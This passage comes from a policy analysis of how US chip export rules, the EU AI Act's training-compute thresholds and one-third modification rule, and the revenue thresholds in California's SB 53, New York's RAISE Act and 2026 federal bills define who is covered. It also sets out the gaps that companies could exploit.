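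The 12 million TPP threshold applies to data centres anywhere in the world, and customers from Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo count as well as Chinese ones. A supplier needs a licence only if it knows that a data centre will exceed the threshold, but "knowledge" in export law includes awareness of a high probability, so a supplier can't avoid the rule by not asking. If a data centre takes on customers from any of these places after it has received its chips, the operator needs a licence.

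How many chips fit under the threshold depends on how fast they are.

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips in 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 (2020) | 4,992 | about 2,400 |
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | about 15,800 | about 760 |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | about 570 |
| Nvidia GB300 | about 60,000 | 200 |

Nvidia packs GB300s into racks of 72, so fewer than three racks reach the 12 million TPP threshold. The threshold will cover fewer chips with every new generation unless the bureau raises it. That may suit the bureau, because 12 million TPP is the same amount of computing power however many chips it takes, and the bureau wants to keep Chinese companies from the computing power needed to train or run advanced models.

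A Chinese company with a licence from the bureau for 75,000 H200s may install nearly a hundred times as much computing power in China as it could rent from one foreign data centre before the supplier reached the 12 million TPP threshold and needed a licence. The two rules differ partly because the government uses the 50 percent limit to cap a trade it has decided to allow, and the 12 million threshold to decide which foreign data centres to look at.

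### Splitting sites and customers

The threshold applies to the computing power that Chinese companies use, whatever the size of the data centre. An operator with 50,000 H100s may rent 700 of them to Chinese customers without a licence, because 700 H100s total about 11 million TPP. Usage by all Chinese customers is added together, so forty start-ups with 20 chips each would put the operator over the threshold, although none of them could train a large model.

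The bureau also adds together the computing power of linked sites. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to work out whether the bureau would combine them, and to consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese-owned customers from the rest. An operator could, for example, rent Chinese customers 11 million TPP at each of five sites that share no workloads or data, for a total of 55 million TPP, or about 3,500 H100s, without needing a licence.

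Separate sites are a poor substitute for one large machine for training a large model. But five separate sites can run a finished model for users almost as well as one, because each user's question goes to one small group of chips. The bureau wanted to limit both uses, but the separation rule seriously hinders only training.

A Chinese company could also split its demand among operators, because the threshold applies to each data centre, or set of linked data centres, rather than to each customer. If one company rented 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators, it would have 7,000 H100s and none of the operators would exceed 12 million TPP. The small-order exception in the Diffusion Rule had a similar gap. The bureau might argue that the customer had linked the ten sites if its software spread work across them, since links can be purely digital. But each operator would see only its own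 700 chips and would have no way of knowing that the customer was using the others.

Cloud companies rarely give a customer the same chips all day, so it matters whether the threshold applies to peak or average use. Suppose Chinese customers use 3,000 H100s for six hours a day. Their peak use is 47 million TPP, almost four times the threshold, but their average over the day is just under 12 million. The average is closer to the amount of computing a model developer gets, which depends on time as well as the chip speed that TPP measures. Peak use is easier to check and harder to hide. Morrison Foerster lists the threshold and the way the bureau aggregates sites among the main issues for companies to raise in comments, which are due by 19 January 2027.

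Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November, to get a licence. After that, the bureau says, they could "face future export restrictions". Some will probably reduce what they rent to Chinese customers to just below 12 million TPP, like the US banks that stayed just below $10 billion in assets, but it is too early for figures. Morrison Foerster also thinks the bureau's statements about whether some of these older arrangements were legal could be challenged.

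The Bureau of Industry and Security has responded to evasion by threatening host countries as well as operators. It says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and could restrict their exports to the United States or require licences for more of their chip purchases. Exporters that use the exemption for US-owned companies in the five high-risk countries have to report every month (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

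### The exemption for recommender systems

Chips that a Chinese company uses for commercial recommender systems do not need a licence. These systems choose which videos a social media app shows or which products an online shop suggests. The bureau's reason is that this use does not pose the same threat to national security as others.

The exemption matters because some of the largest Chinese tenants abroad are companies of this kind. ByteDance, which owned the Singapore company in the first section's Norwegian case, built its business on recommending videos. More than 2,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, at roughly 36,000 TPP each, come to more than 72 million TPP, six times the threshold. The threshold would apply if ByteDance used them to train a chatbot, but not if it used them only to recommend videos.

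An operator cannot tell from the chip itself whether a customer is using it for recommendation or for something else. A customer renting 30 million TPP could describe 20 million as recommendation and leave 10 million to count toward the threshold. It could also run recommendations in the daytime, when people use its app, and train other models at night. Operators can see how hard a customer's chips are working but normally cannot see the customer's programs. Companies also now build some recommender systems with the same kind of neural network as a chatbot.

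The exemption works like a bank relabelling restricted business as ordinary business, and the operator has as much reason as the customer to accept the label. Without the exemption, however, operators would have needed licences for large numbers of chips doing work the government does not want to stop, and the bureau would have had to process the applications.

### Ultimate parents and 50 percent ownership

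Both rules apply the ultimate-parent test to a Chinese group's foreign subsidiaries. The November rule includes them in the count, while the January rule excludes them from the more lenient policy. For example, Tencent may apply to receive H200s in Shenzhen under the case-by-case policy, but an application to send them to its Singapore subsidiary still faces the presumption of denial.

The test depends only on where the top company has its headquarters. A Chinese group can't escape it by setting up more subsidiaries, because they all have the same parent. It might escape by moving its headquarters to another country or by putting a foreign holding company above the Chinese one. The bureau seems to have expected this. It tells data centres, foundries and exporters to look for any direct or indirect ownership or control by people in China or the other listed countries, which is a much wider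 check than the headquarters test.

US export law also has a stricter test that is not currently in force. The bureau's Entity List names foreign organisations that need a licence to buy controlled American goods, and the bureau usually refuses these licences. For years, a listing did not automatically cover an organisation's legally separate subsidiaries. In September 2025 the bureau extended the restrictions to companies at least 50 percent owned by listed organisations, adding their stakes together. That November, during a trade truce with China, it suspended this "Affiliates Rule" for a year. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027.

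The two tests catch different companies.

| Owners of a company in Singapore | Ultimate-parent test | 50 percent rule (suspended) |
|---|---|---|
| One unlisted Chinese group, 100% | Covered | Not covered |
| One listed Chinese company, 55% | Covered | Covered |
| Two listed Chinese companies, 30% and 25%; other investors hold the rest | Depends on who controls it | Covered |
| One listed Chinese company, 49% | Depends on who controls it | Not covered |

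The last row shows how a company could respond to the 50 percent rule. A listed owner with 55 percent of a subsidiary could sell a 6 percent stake to a business partner, which would take the subsidiary out of the rule but leave the owner enough votes to run it. Ownership percentages are easy to verify where share registers are public, but they are also easy to change. A test based on control would be harder to avoid without actually giving up control, but also harder for an exporter to apply from outside.

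The suspension also affects the January rule, which requires an exporter seeking case-by-case review to confirm that no party to the sale is subject to the Entity List. While the Affiliates Rule is suspended, an unlisted Chinese subsidiary of a listed company does not automatically fail that condition. If the suspension ends in January, exporters will have to trace the ownership of every Chinese buyer before they can ship, including buyers whose licences the bureau has already approved.

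## Training-compute thresholds for AI models and the EU's one-third rule

US export rules are based on the chips a customer can use, whereas the EU's AI Act and California's law on frontier models are based on training compute. Both laws give developers extra duties once a model passes a fixed threshold. Under the EU regime, a company that modifies another company's model also takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The modifying company has to track this ratio, but the original developer has the figure for the denominator and may never publish it.

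The European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models only since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, so there is little evidence of how firms respond to regulatory pressure. Most of the available evidence comes from the rules, technical studies and forecasts.

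### The 10^25 and 10^26 thresholds

Under the AI Act, a provider is a company that develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed for it, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. A provider whose model poses "systemic risk" must evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A model is classed as posing systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has such capabilities.

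President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, as Ansari (2026) notes in *Beyond Training*. That is ten times the EU's 10^25 threshold for systemic risk. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act also use 10^26 FLOP to define a frontier model, and both add a revenue test for the largest developers.

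Providers can contest the EU's threshold because it is a presumption, unlike California's, which is a definition. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) require a provider to estimate its compute before the main training run and to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass 10^25. The provider can argue that the model is less capable than its compute would indicate, but it bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It cannot get an exemption on the basis of its safety measures.

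The EU threshold is not entirely fixed, because the Act compares each model with the most advanced ones. The Commission does not tie the comparison to a set level of capability, and it considers how far a model exceeds 10^25 FLOP. A provider at 1.2 × 10^25 could therefore argue that the leading developers have moved far ahead. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that it could do so for ESM3, a biology model trained with 10^24 FLOP, partly because the model takes in and produces an unusual type of data.

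### What the Commission counts

In its guidelines, the Commission generally counts all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, although they aren't binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

| Counted toward 10^25 | Not counted |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Evaluations and safety testing |
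| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer throws away | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training each of the models whose weights the developer merges | Training the larger model from which the developer distils a smaller one |
| | Training reward models and other helper models |
| | Exploratory research and failed experiments |

A provider may estimate the total from its hardware:

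C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L the running time in seconds, H a chip's peak speed and U the share of that speed the run achieves. Ten thousand H100s running for 30 days at 40 percent of peak speed perform 1.03 × 10^25 operations, based on the Commission's peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second per chip. At 38 percent they perform 9.7 × 10^24, which is under the threshold. Unlike TPP, the count does not depend on how many bits each operation uses.

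For many language models, a provider can instead use the model's size:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model), and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. The Commission accepts either method if the provider judges the result accurate to within 30 percent.

*Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, compared the two methods on 23 estimates and found that they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. If the size formula gives 9 × 10^24 and the hardware formula gives 1.26 × 10^25, the provider's choice of method decides whether the model crosses the threshold. The study recommended that providers report both results and use the geometric mean, which here is 1.06 × 10^25, but the Commission left the choice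 of method to providers.

### Reinforcement learning, synthetic data and distillation

The compute spent after pre-training is no longer always about 1 percent of the pre-training total. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that about 20 percent of the compute for DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model trained to reason step by step, went to later training. They admit they probably would not have predicted such a shift a year earlier.

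Much of that later work is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training reinforces the successful attempts. Generating the attempts can take far more compute than learning from them. In AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program that learned by playing against itself, generating one move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while training on that move took about 10^11. Leaving out the compute used to generate moves would therefore miss more than 99 percent of the total. Erben and colleagues would count that compute, because the moves depended on the model's state at the time and would have been much less useful for training another model.

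The Commission's general rule gives the same result for the 10^25 threshold. For models without systemic risk, however, the Commission counts only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". A developer could argue that generating attempts contributes only indirectly, although Erben and colleagues interpret almost the same words more broadly.

For synthetic data, the Commission asks whether the data are public, while Erben and colleagues ask whether another developer could reuse them. Suppose a developer spends 8 × 10^24 FLOP on training and 3 × 10^24 on generating its own training text. If it keeps the text private, the total is 1.1 × 10^25 and the model is over the threshold. If it publishes the text, the Commission's exclusion could bring the count for the same model down to 8 × 10^24. However, the developer has a reason not to publish, because competitors would also get the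 text.

Distillation leaves a larger gap. A developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, and the small model gains much of the large one's ability. The Commission does not count the compute that trained the large model toward the small model's total, even if it was 10^27 FLOP. A company that distils its own model may gain little, since the Commission treats a provider's later development of a model as part of the same model. But an outside company that trains on the large model's answers could end up with a much more capable model than its own compute would normally produce.

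Merging, by contrast, can make the compute count overstate a model's capability. A developer that combines two models of 6 × 10^24 FLOP each has to count 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, although the combined model is not twice as capable. Erben and colleagues warn that rules like this could steer developers away from useful techniques and toward those that add less to the count.

They found that helper models were the hardest case. To improve its Tülu model, the research institute AllenAI collected answers from a pool of other companies' models and had another capable model grade them. Only the final step changed Tülu's own parameters. AllenAI could measure that step, but a developer usually can't find out how much compute went into someone else's model. The Commission excludes helper models, which spares developers a calculation they usually can't do but makes the count less complete.

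### The one-third rule for modified models

Many companies take an existing model and train it further on their own data. The AI Act does not specify when such a company becomes a provider itself. The Commission considers it one only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats a modification that uses more than a third of the original training compute as a sign of such a change.

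For a base model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the one-third threshold is 10^25 FLOP. A company that fine-tunes the model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP normally has no provider duties, but one that uses 1.2 × 10^25 becomes the provider of the modified model. Because the base model is above the systemic-risk threshold, the Commission presumes that the modified model poses systemic risk too. The company must then notify the Commission and manage the risks, although its documentation need cover only the modification.

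The same modification has a different result on a larger base model.

| Base model's training compute | One third | Modification of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^25 | 1 × 10^25 | Modifier becomes a provider |
| 9 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 | No provider duties |
| 3 × 10^26 | 1 × 10^26 | No provider duties |

A company that trains a model from scratch with 2 × 10^25 FLOP exceeds the systemic-risk threshold. A company that uses the same amount of compute to modify the second model in the table has no provider duties, and probably ends up with the more capable model.

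The Commission defends the ratio with the size formula. If the original developer trained a model with P parameters on D tokens, and a modifier trains it on another d tokens, the share is

6Pd / 6PD = d / D

The number of parameters cancels out, so the threshold is in effect a third of the data the original developer used. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 12.5 trillion tokens takes 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and a modifier may add about 4.2 trillion tokens. With three times as many parameters and the same data, training the base model takes 9 × 10^25 FLOP, but the modifier may still add only about 4.2 trillion tokens. The larger allowance in FLOP only offsets the extra compute a larger model needs for each token.

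This defence fails when a base model took more compute because its developer used more data. If the 400-billion-parameter model had been trained on 37.5 trillion tokens, it would also have taken 9 × 10^25 FLOP. A modifier could then train a model of the same size on another 12.5 trillion tokens, three times as many as before, without exceeding the one-third threshold.

The Commission expects few modifications to pass the one-third mark at present and describes the rule as forward-looking. If the estimate for DeepSeek's R1 is right, pre-training took 80 percent of the total compute and later training took 20 percent, so the later training used a quarter as much compute as pre-training. An outside company could have done the same later training on the same base model and stayed under one-third, even though that training greatly improved the model's reasoning.

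Responsibility for smaller modifications is unclear. The law firm Orrick infers in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) that the original provider remains responsible, even though the Act does not require the modifier to report the change. Orrick advises providers to add reporting duties to their licences, but this is harder for open models, because extra restrictions can disqualify a provider from the Act's open-source exemption.

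In another study for the Commission's research centre, *A framework to categorise modified general-purpose AI models as new models*, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) proposed looking at how the model's behaviour changes. According to the abstract, a regulator could compare a model's capabilities or individual answers before and after the modification, or fall back on proxies such as compute and data. Comparing behaviour would catch a small modification with a large effect. The advantage of using compute is that a company can calculate it before starting work.

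California's law has no comparable ratio. A company counts as a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations to train a model.

### Unknown originals and repeated modifications

A provider must give the Commission its model's training compute on request, or automatically if the figure passes 10^25 FLOP, but it need not tell customers. If a modifier can't be expected to know the figure and can't estimate it, the Commission uses a fixed threshold instead of the ratio. The threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for other general-purpose models.

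| Original model | Modifier's threshold if it knows the figure | Threshold if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Systemic risk, 3 × 10^25 FLOP | 1 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| No systemic risk, 6 × 10^24 FLOP | 2 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^22 |
| Systemic risk by designation, 10^24 FLOP | 3.3 × 10^23 | 3.3 × 10^24 |

In the first two rows, a modifier that doesn't know the original model's compute loses most of its allowance. In the second row, the allowance is sixty times smaller. In the third, the modifier gets a larger allowance if it doesn't know the compute. The April 2025 draft used fixed thresholds throughout, as the law firms Mason Hayes & Curran and Pinsent Masons described at the time. The change to a ratio therefore helped companies that modify large models whose compute is public.

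A modifier can raise the denominator only by choosing a bigger base model. The original provider could raise it for its customers by overstating the model's training compute. Once a model is well above 10^25 FLOP, reporting a higher figure adds no duties, and the 30 percent error margin allows some overstatement. If a provider reports 3 × 10^25, the true figure could be anywhere from 2.1 to 3.9 × 10^25, which would put the one-third threshold between 0.7 and 1.3 × 10^25. There is no sign that any provider has overstated its compute for this purpose.

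The guidelines don't make clear whether the compute used in successive modifications is added together. Suppose a company modifies the 3 × 10^25 FLOP model three times, using 4 × 10^24 FLOP each time. Each modification uses less than a third of the original compute, but the total is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than a third. Orrick advises companies to keep a running total because the Act and the guidelines emphasise cumulative compute and a model's whole life cycle.

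If the Commission instead judged each round of modification separately, it would also have to decide whether earlier rounds enlarge the denominator. If they did, a company that used just under a third each time could raise the total from 3 × 10^25 FLOP to about 4 × 10^25, then 5.3 × 10^25, then 7.1 × 10^25. It would have used more compute on its modifications than the original developer used for training, without becoming a provider. The rule also doesn't address sister companies that carry out one round each.

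### Raising the threshold or tying it to the largest model

France and Germany pressed the Commission in 2025 to raise the 10^25 threshold and lighten the burden on their own companies, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher who has long warned about the technology's risks, also supported a revision. The Commission can change the number through a delegated act, without a new law.

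The Commission has not yet updated the 10^25 threshold. An internal note listed a review of it among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that in April the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, although tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 in the following months. The 2026 law that amended the Act postponed its rules for high-risk systems but kept the original timetable for general-purpose models, the National Law Review notes. In September Ansari still listed the 10^25 threshold as in force.

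Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26, because the lower figure would cover older models that probably pose no systemic risk. They thought a compute threshold worked best for picking out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Kumar and Manning's forecasts suggest that no fixed threshold will single out that group for long.

| Threshold | Median forecast of models above it by the end of 2028 | 90 percent interval |
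|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 81 | 45 to 148 |

By Kumar and Manning's yearly figures, the number of models above 10^25 FLOP reaches about 80 around the start of 2027. Raising the threshold tenfold, to 10^26 FLOP, would therefore delay the point at which it covers that many models by only about two years.

The alternative tested is a relative threshold of a tenth of the compute of the largest model so far, which covers a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. It also fits the wording of the EU AI Act, which defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models.

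A threshold set at a tenth of the largest model's training compute can exempt a model that has not changed. If the largest model goes from 10^27 to 4 × 10^27 FLOP, the threshold rises from 10^26 to 4 × 10^26, and a smaller company whose model took 2 × 10^26 no longer has any extra duties. The company with the largest model may benefit too, because its own medium-sized models may drop below the threshold.

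Regulators could keep a model covered once it has passed the threshold. After four years they would have about 60 models to watch, fewer than under either fixed threshold. But a newcomer that trained an identical model a year later would not be covered. Developers would also need to know the size of the largest training run, which its owner may keep secret. Erben and colleagues suggest basing the threshold on the trend across several leading models, which would make it depend less on any one company.

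Whether these releases matter depends on the purpose of the threshold. If the Commission wants early warning of new capabilities, a relative threshold works because it identifies the leading models. If it wants safeguards on every model above a certain level of danger, the threshold should fall as algorithms improve. Erben and colleagues raise this question without settling it. They add that a model can become less dangerous as society builds defences, which would make releasing it reasonable. The reduction has to be shown for each kind of danger, and the existence of a larger model is not evidence of it.

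### Compute used when a model runs

A trained model also uses compute each time it answers, and it can often do better by reasoning at greater length or by producing many answers and choosing the best. The EU and US thresholds don't count this compute. Ansari gives an illustrative example of a capability that might need 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answers in one pass, but only 10^24 if it uses more compute to answer. The trade-off varies by task.

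Ansari draws on Pistillo and Villalobos, who identified four ways to build a highly capable model below a training threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using extra compute at run time. The Commission's rules on fine-tuning and reused weights address some of these methods. Its compute count does not cover run-time compute, which depends on what customers do after the provider has made its estimate.

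A developer that replaces training compute with run-time compute spends more money on every answer. Suppose a model needs 10^15 FLOP for an ordinary answer and 100 times as much for an answer that matches a larger model's. The 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP saved in training would be enough for about a billion such answers. A popular chatbot would use that up, so its developer has good reason to train the larger model and pass the threshold. Someone who wants a few hundred answers about how to make a weapon would hardly notice the cost, so a training threshold is least useful against that kind of misuse.

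### Compute as a first filter

These gaps have led some researchers to reject compute thresholds. Ansari cites Sara Hooker, who argues that the link between training compute and risk is neither stable nor steadily increasing. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, objects that a single-number threshold departs from the Act's original technology-neutral approach. Experiments with small models support part of the criticism. Erben and colleagues describe a model with 1.3 billion parameters whose score on a school mathematics test rose from 45 to 68 percent after extra training that used about 2 percent of the compute from its original training. But small models still reason less flexibly across subjects than large ones, and compute predicts average performance over many tasks much better than performance on any single task.

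Defenders see training compute as a filter. Heim and Koessler consider it the most suitable one, because it correlates with capability and risk and regulators can obtain the figure early in development. Tests of a model's abilities are more direct, but they require a model to test. Ansari, who wants new rules for when models are in use, also accepts training compute as a first screen.

Outsiders can partly check a model's declared compute. Erben and colleagues suggest comparing it with the model's test scores and investigating models that score unusually well for the compute declared. A high score could mean an undeclared training run or just a better algorithm. Cloud companies' records would be better evidence, but it is unclear whether the AI Act gives the Commission access to them.

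A filter's mistakes are acceptable if a later step corrects them. The EU's later steps are better at clearing harmless models above 10^25 than at catching dangerous ones below it, because a provider above the threshold knows about the problem and can submit arguments. If a distilled model is dangerous but falls below 10^25, its provider has no duty to notify the Commission, which has to find the model itself or wait for an alert from its scientific panel.

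## Revenue thresholds for AI developers and the affiliates that count

Under California's SB 53, anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP is a frontier developer, and a frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, most of the law's obligations apply only to large developers. The main one, as Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) describes it, is to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" for managing risk.

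The $500 million revenue threshold is fixed, like the $10 billion asset threshold for US banks, but AI revenue can grow much faster than a bank's assets. A lab with revenue of $100 million in 2026 and $3 billion in 2027 does not become a large developer until January 2028, because the law uses revenue from the previous calendar year.

### Four company structures under SB 53

SB 53 defines an affiliate as a person "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" another, directly or through intermediaries, but does not define control.

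The simplest case is a lab inside a larger group. Alphabet had revenue of about $350 billion in 2024, so Google DeepMind would count as part of a large developer even if it sold nothing itself. Companies can also be linked because one person controls them. Elon Musk controlled both SpaceX and xAI before SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, so SpaceX's revenue would have counted toward xAI's total even without the purchase.

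A large minority investor is harder to classify. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* reads the affiliates as "potentially including major investors". Microsoft held about 27 percent of OpenAI after the company reorganised in October 2025, but OpenAI's nonprofit foundation appoints the board, so Microsoft probably does not control it. OpenAI exceeds the threshold either way, because it earns billions of dollars a year on its own. But a lab with $40 million of revenue and a 30 percent shareholder the size of Microsoft would be far above the threshold if the shareholder controlled it, and far below it otherwise.

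OpenAI also shows that a nonprofit parent makes very little difference. The foundation controls the company, so the two are affiliates and their combined revenue counts toward the threshold. The result is the same if the nonprofit trains the models and a subsidiary sells them.

The last structure is a well-funded lab with little revenue. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, raised about $3 billion within a year without a product to sell. Money from shareholders is not revenue, so a company like this could train a frontier model without becoming a large developer. *The Best AI Bill Congress Hasn't Introduced Yet*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses Safe Superintelligence as its example of the same gap in a June 2026 federal draft that also had a revenue test. Donations may be treated differently, because American nonprofits report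 them as revenue. A $600 million gift could then make a nonprofit lab a large developer, while the same amount of venture capital would not affect a company's status.

### New York's RAISE Act

Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that New York's original RAISE Act covered companies that had spent more than $5 million on computing for a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total. Amendments replaced this with California's test of $500 million in revenue over the previous calendar year, including affiliates' revenue. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

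The amendment removed some companies from the heavier tier. At 40 percent of its peak speed, an Nvidia H100 needs about 70 million hours to perform 10^26 operations. At $2 an hour, that costs $140 million, so almost any company that trained a frontier model from scratch would have met the original test. A lab that has spent billions on computing but has little revenue does not meet the new one.

Two differences from California remain. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that New York exempts accredited universities doing academic research, and covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. New York's definitions, which IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* sets out, also treat a "group of persons acting in concert" as one person. New York could use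 that definition to treat two companies with no common owner as one if they divide the training and selling of a model between them.

### Restructurings that would change a lab's status

Suppose a lab earns $50 million a year, and SB 53 treats it as a large developer only because its parent earns $10 billion.

| Change | Would the lab still be a large developer? |
|---|---|
| The parent moves the lab into a new subsidiary or another country | Yes |
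| The parent puts a nonprofit that it controls above the lab | Yes |
| The parent cuts its stake to 49 percent but keeps the right to appoint the board | Probably, because it still has control |
| The parent swaps its shares for non-voting ones and gives up its board seats | Probably not, whatever share of the profits it keeps |
| The parent sells the lab to an unrelated company with little revenue | No |

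The fourth row shows the one arrangement that a group could use without giving up much money. In June 2025, Meta bought 49 percent of Scale AI, which supplies training data, in non-voting shares. The deal was not a way around SB 53, since Scale does not train frontier models and SB 53 was not yet law, but it shows that large companies are willing to invest on such terms. A parent that does this gives up its legal power over the lab, although it may keep influence as the lab's main customer or chip supplier.

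The law does not state which date determines whether a company counts as an affiliate. If a parent sells its lab on 30 December, the parent is no longer an affiliate on 1 January, but it was one while it earned the previous year's revenue.

A lab whose own revenue is near the threshold has an easier way to stay below it, through its accounting. Suppose customers pay $600 million for its model through a cloud company that keeps a fifth. The lab records either $600 million or $480 million in revenue, depending on whether accounting rules treat the lab or the cloud company as the seller.

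No developer appears to have tried any of this to avoid SB 53, and few would gain from it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft have revenues so far above $500 million that no plausible sale or relabelling would take them below it. OpenAI's 2025 reorganisation changed its investors' rights but not its status under the law. Complying with the law is also less of a burden than giving up control of a frontier lab.

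### Revenue, research spending or training cost

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that rules on frontier AI largely agree on how to govern developers but differ in what they cover. Revenue is a practical test because companies already calculate it, auditors check it, and a start-up with no income avoids compliance costs. But revenue measures sales, so a threshold based on it can miss a company that is dangerous before it sells anything.

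In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that the law cover large developers instead of particular models, and suggest spending on AI research and development as the trigger. They argue that some of the risk comes from the software built around a model and from the computing power used to run it. A trigger based on a model's training would miss both, and would go out of date quickly. A spending trigger would cover a lab like Safe Superintelligence as soon as it spent enough.

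Outsiders can't easily check research spending, especially at private companies, and much of it depends on how a company allocates shared costs. A company that buys $1 billion of chips and uses them both to train models and to answer customers' questions has to decide how much of the cost was research. If it assigns 40 percent to training, it counts $400 million as research.

Training cost, which New York dropped, is narrower and easier to understate. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that some proposed accounting rules would let developers leave out large parts of their work, for example by counting only the final model's full training run or by excluding discarded branches. A developer that spent $70 million on its final run and $50 million on versions it abandoned would then report $70 million and stay below a $100 million threshold. The paper would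 also count the cost of a larger "teacher" model used for distillation. Which models a dollar threshold covers also depends on the price of computing. If that price halves, the $140 million training run above costs $70 million, and an equally capable model falls below the threshold.

### The federal bills of 2026

Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the Great American AI Act of June, the year's first federal draft to address frontier models in detail, largely followed the states' definitions and included a revenue threshold. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets two tiers above the 10^26 line, and a company must meet both a revenue test and a research spending test to enter a tier.

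| Rule | Revenue | AI development spending | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and amended RAISE Act, "large" | above $500 million | no test | previous calendar year |
| FRONTIER Act, "large" | above $50 million | at least $1 billion | previous 36 months |
| FRONTIER Act, "very large" | above $5 billion | at least $10 billion | previous 36 months |

All the amounts include affiliates. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year. Very large ones would also need continuous assessment by a government-licensed verification organisation. Scott Franklin, a Republican sponsor, said the bill would focus on the "handful of companies" building the most powerful models, and defended the link to research investment as a way to avoid one-size-fits-all rules (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced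 AI*).

The bill blocks several of the avoidance methods described above. It counts spending when a company pays or incurs it, whatever its accounts show, so a lab can't stay under the threshold by spreading the cost of $1 billion in chips over five years. It also tests the 36 months before the first day of each month, so pushing a payment from December to January only delays its effect. But the revenue test still excludes a lab that sells nothing, however much it spends, unless interest counts as gross revenue, a term the bill does not define. A lab with $2 billion in the bank at 4 percent earns $80 million a year in interest, which would be enough to pass the $50 million test.

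The July text's definition of affiliates covers an entity that controls another "through an intermediary", which, read literally, leaves out a parent that owns a lab directly. SB 53 avoids this by covering both direct and indirect control. A court would probably correct this mistake, since the bill would otherwise count a grandparent company but not a parent.

The bill would let the Commerce Department raise the thresholds but not lower them, even though the department would have to consider advances in algorithms, which are a reason to lower a compute threshold. If cheaper training let a dangerous developer spend less than $1 billion, the department could not bring it into the upper tiers without an act of Congress.

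Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act. The July version would have barred states from adding similar duties, a clause aimed at the California, New York and Illinois laws, according to her office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Hashim, Irwin and Ford report in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that none of the three main bills now overrides stronger state laws, so companies could face a federal test and several state tests at once.

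The other two bills focus on the models. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. If approval depends only on the model, a lab's revenue and ownership don't affect whether it needs approval. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) says the act would apply to frontier labs but gives no revenue, spending or compute figure.

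### EU fines and the turnover of a whole group

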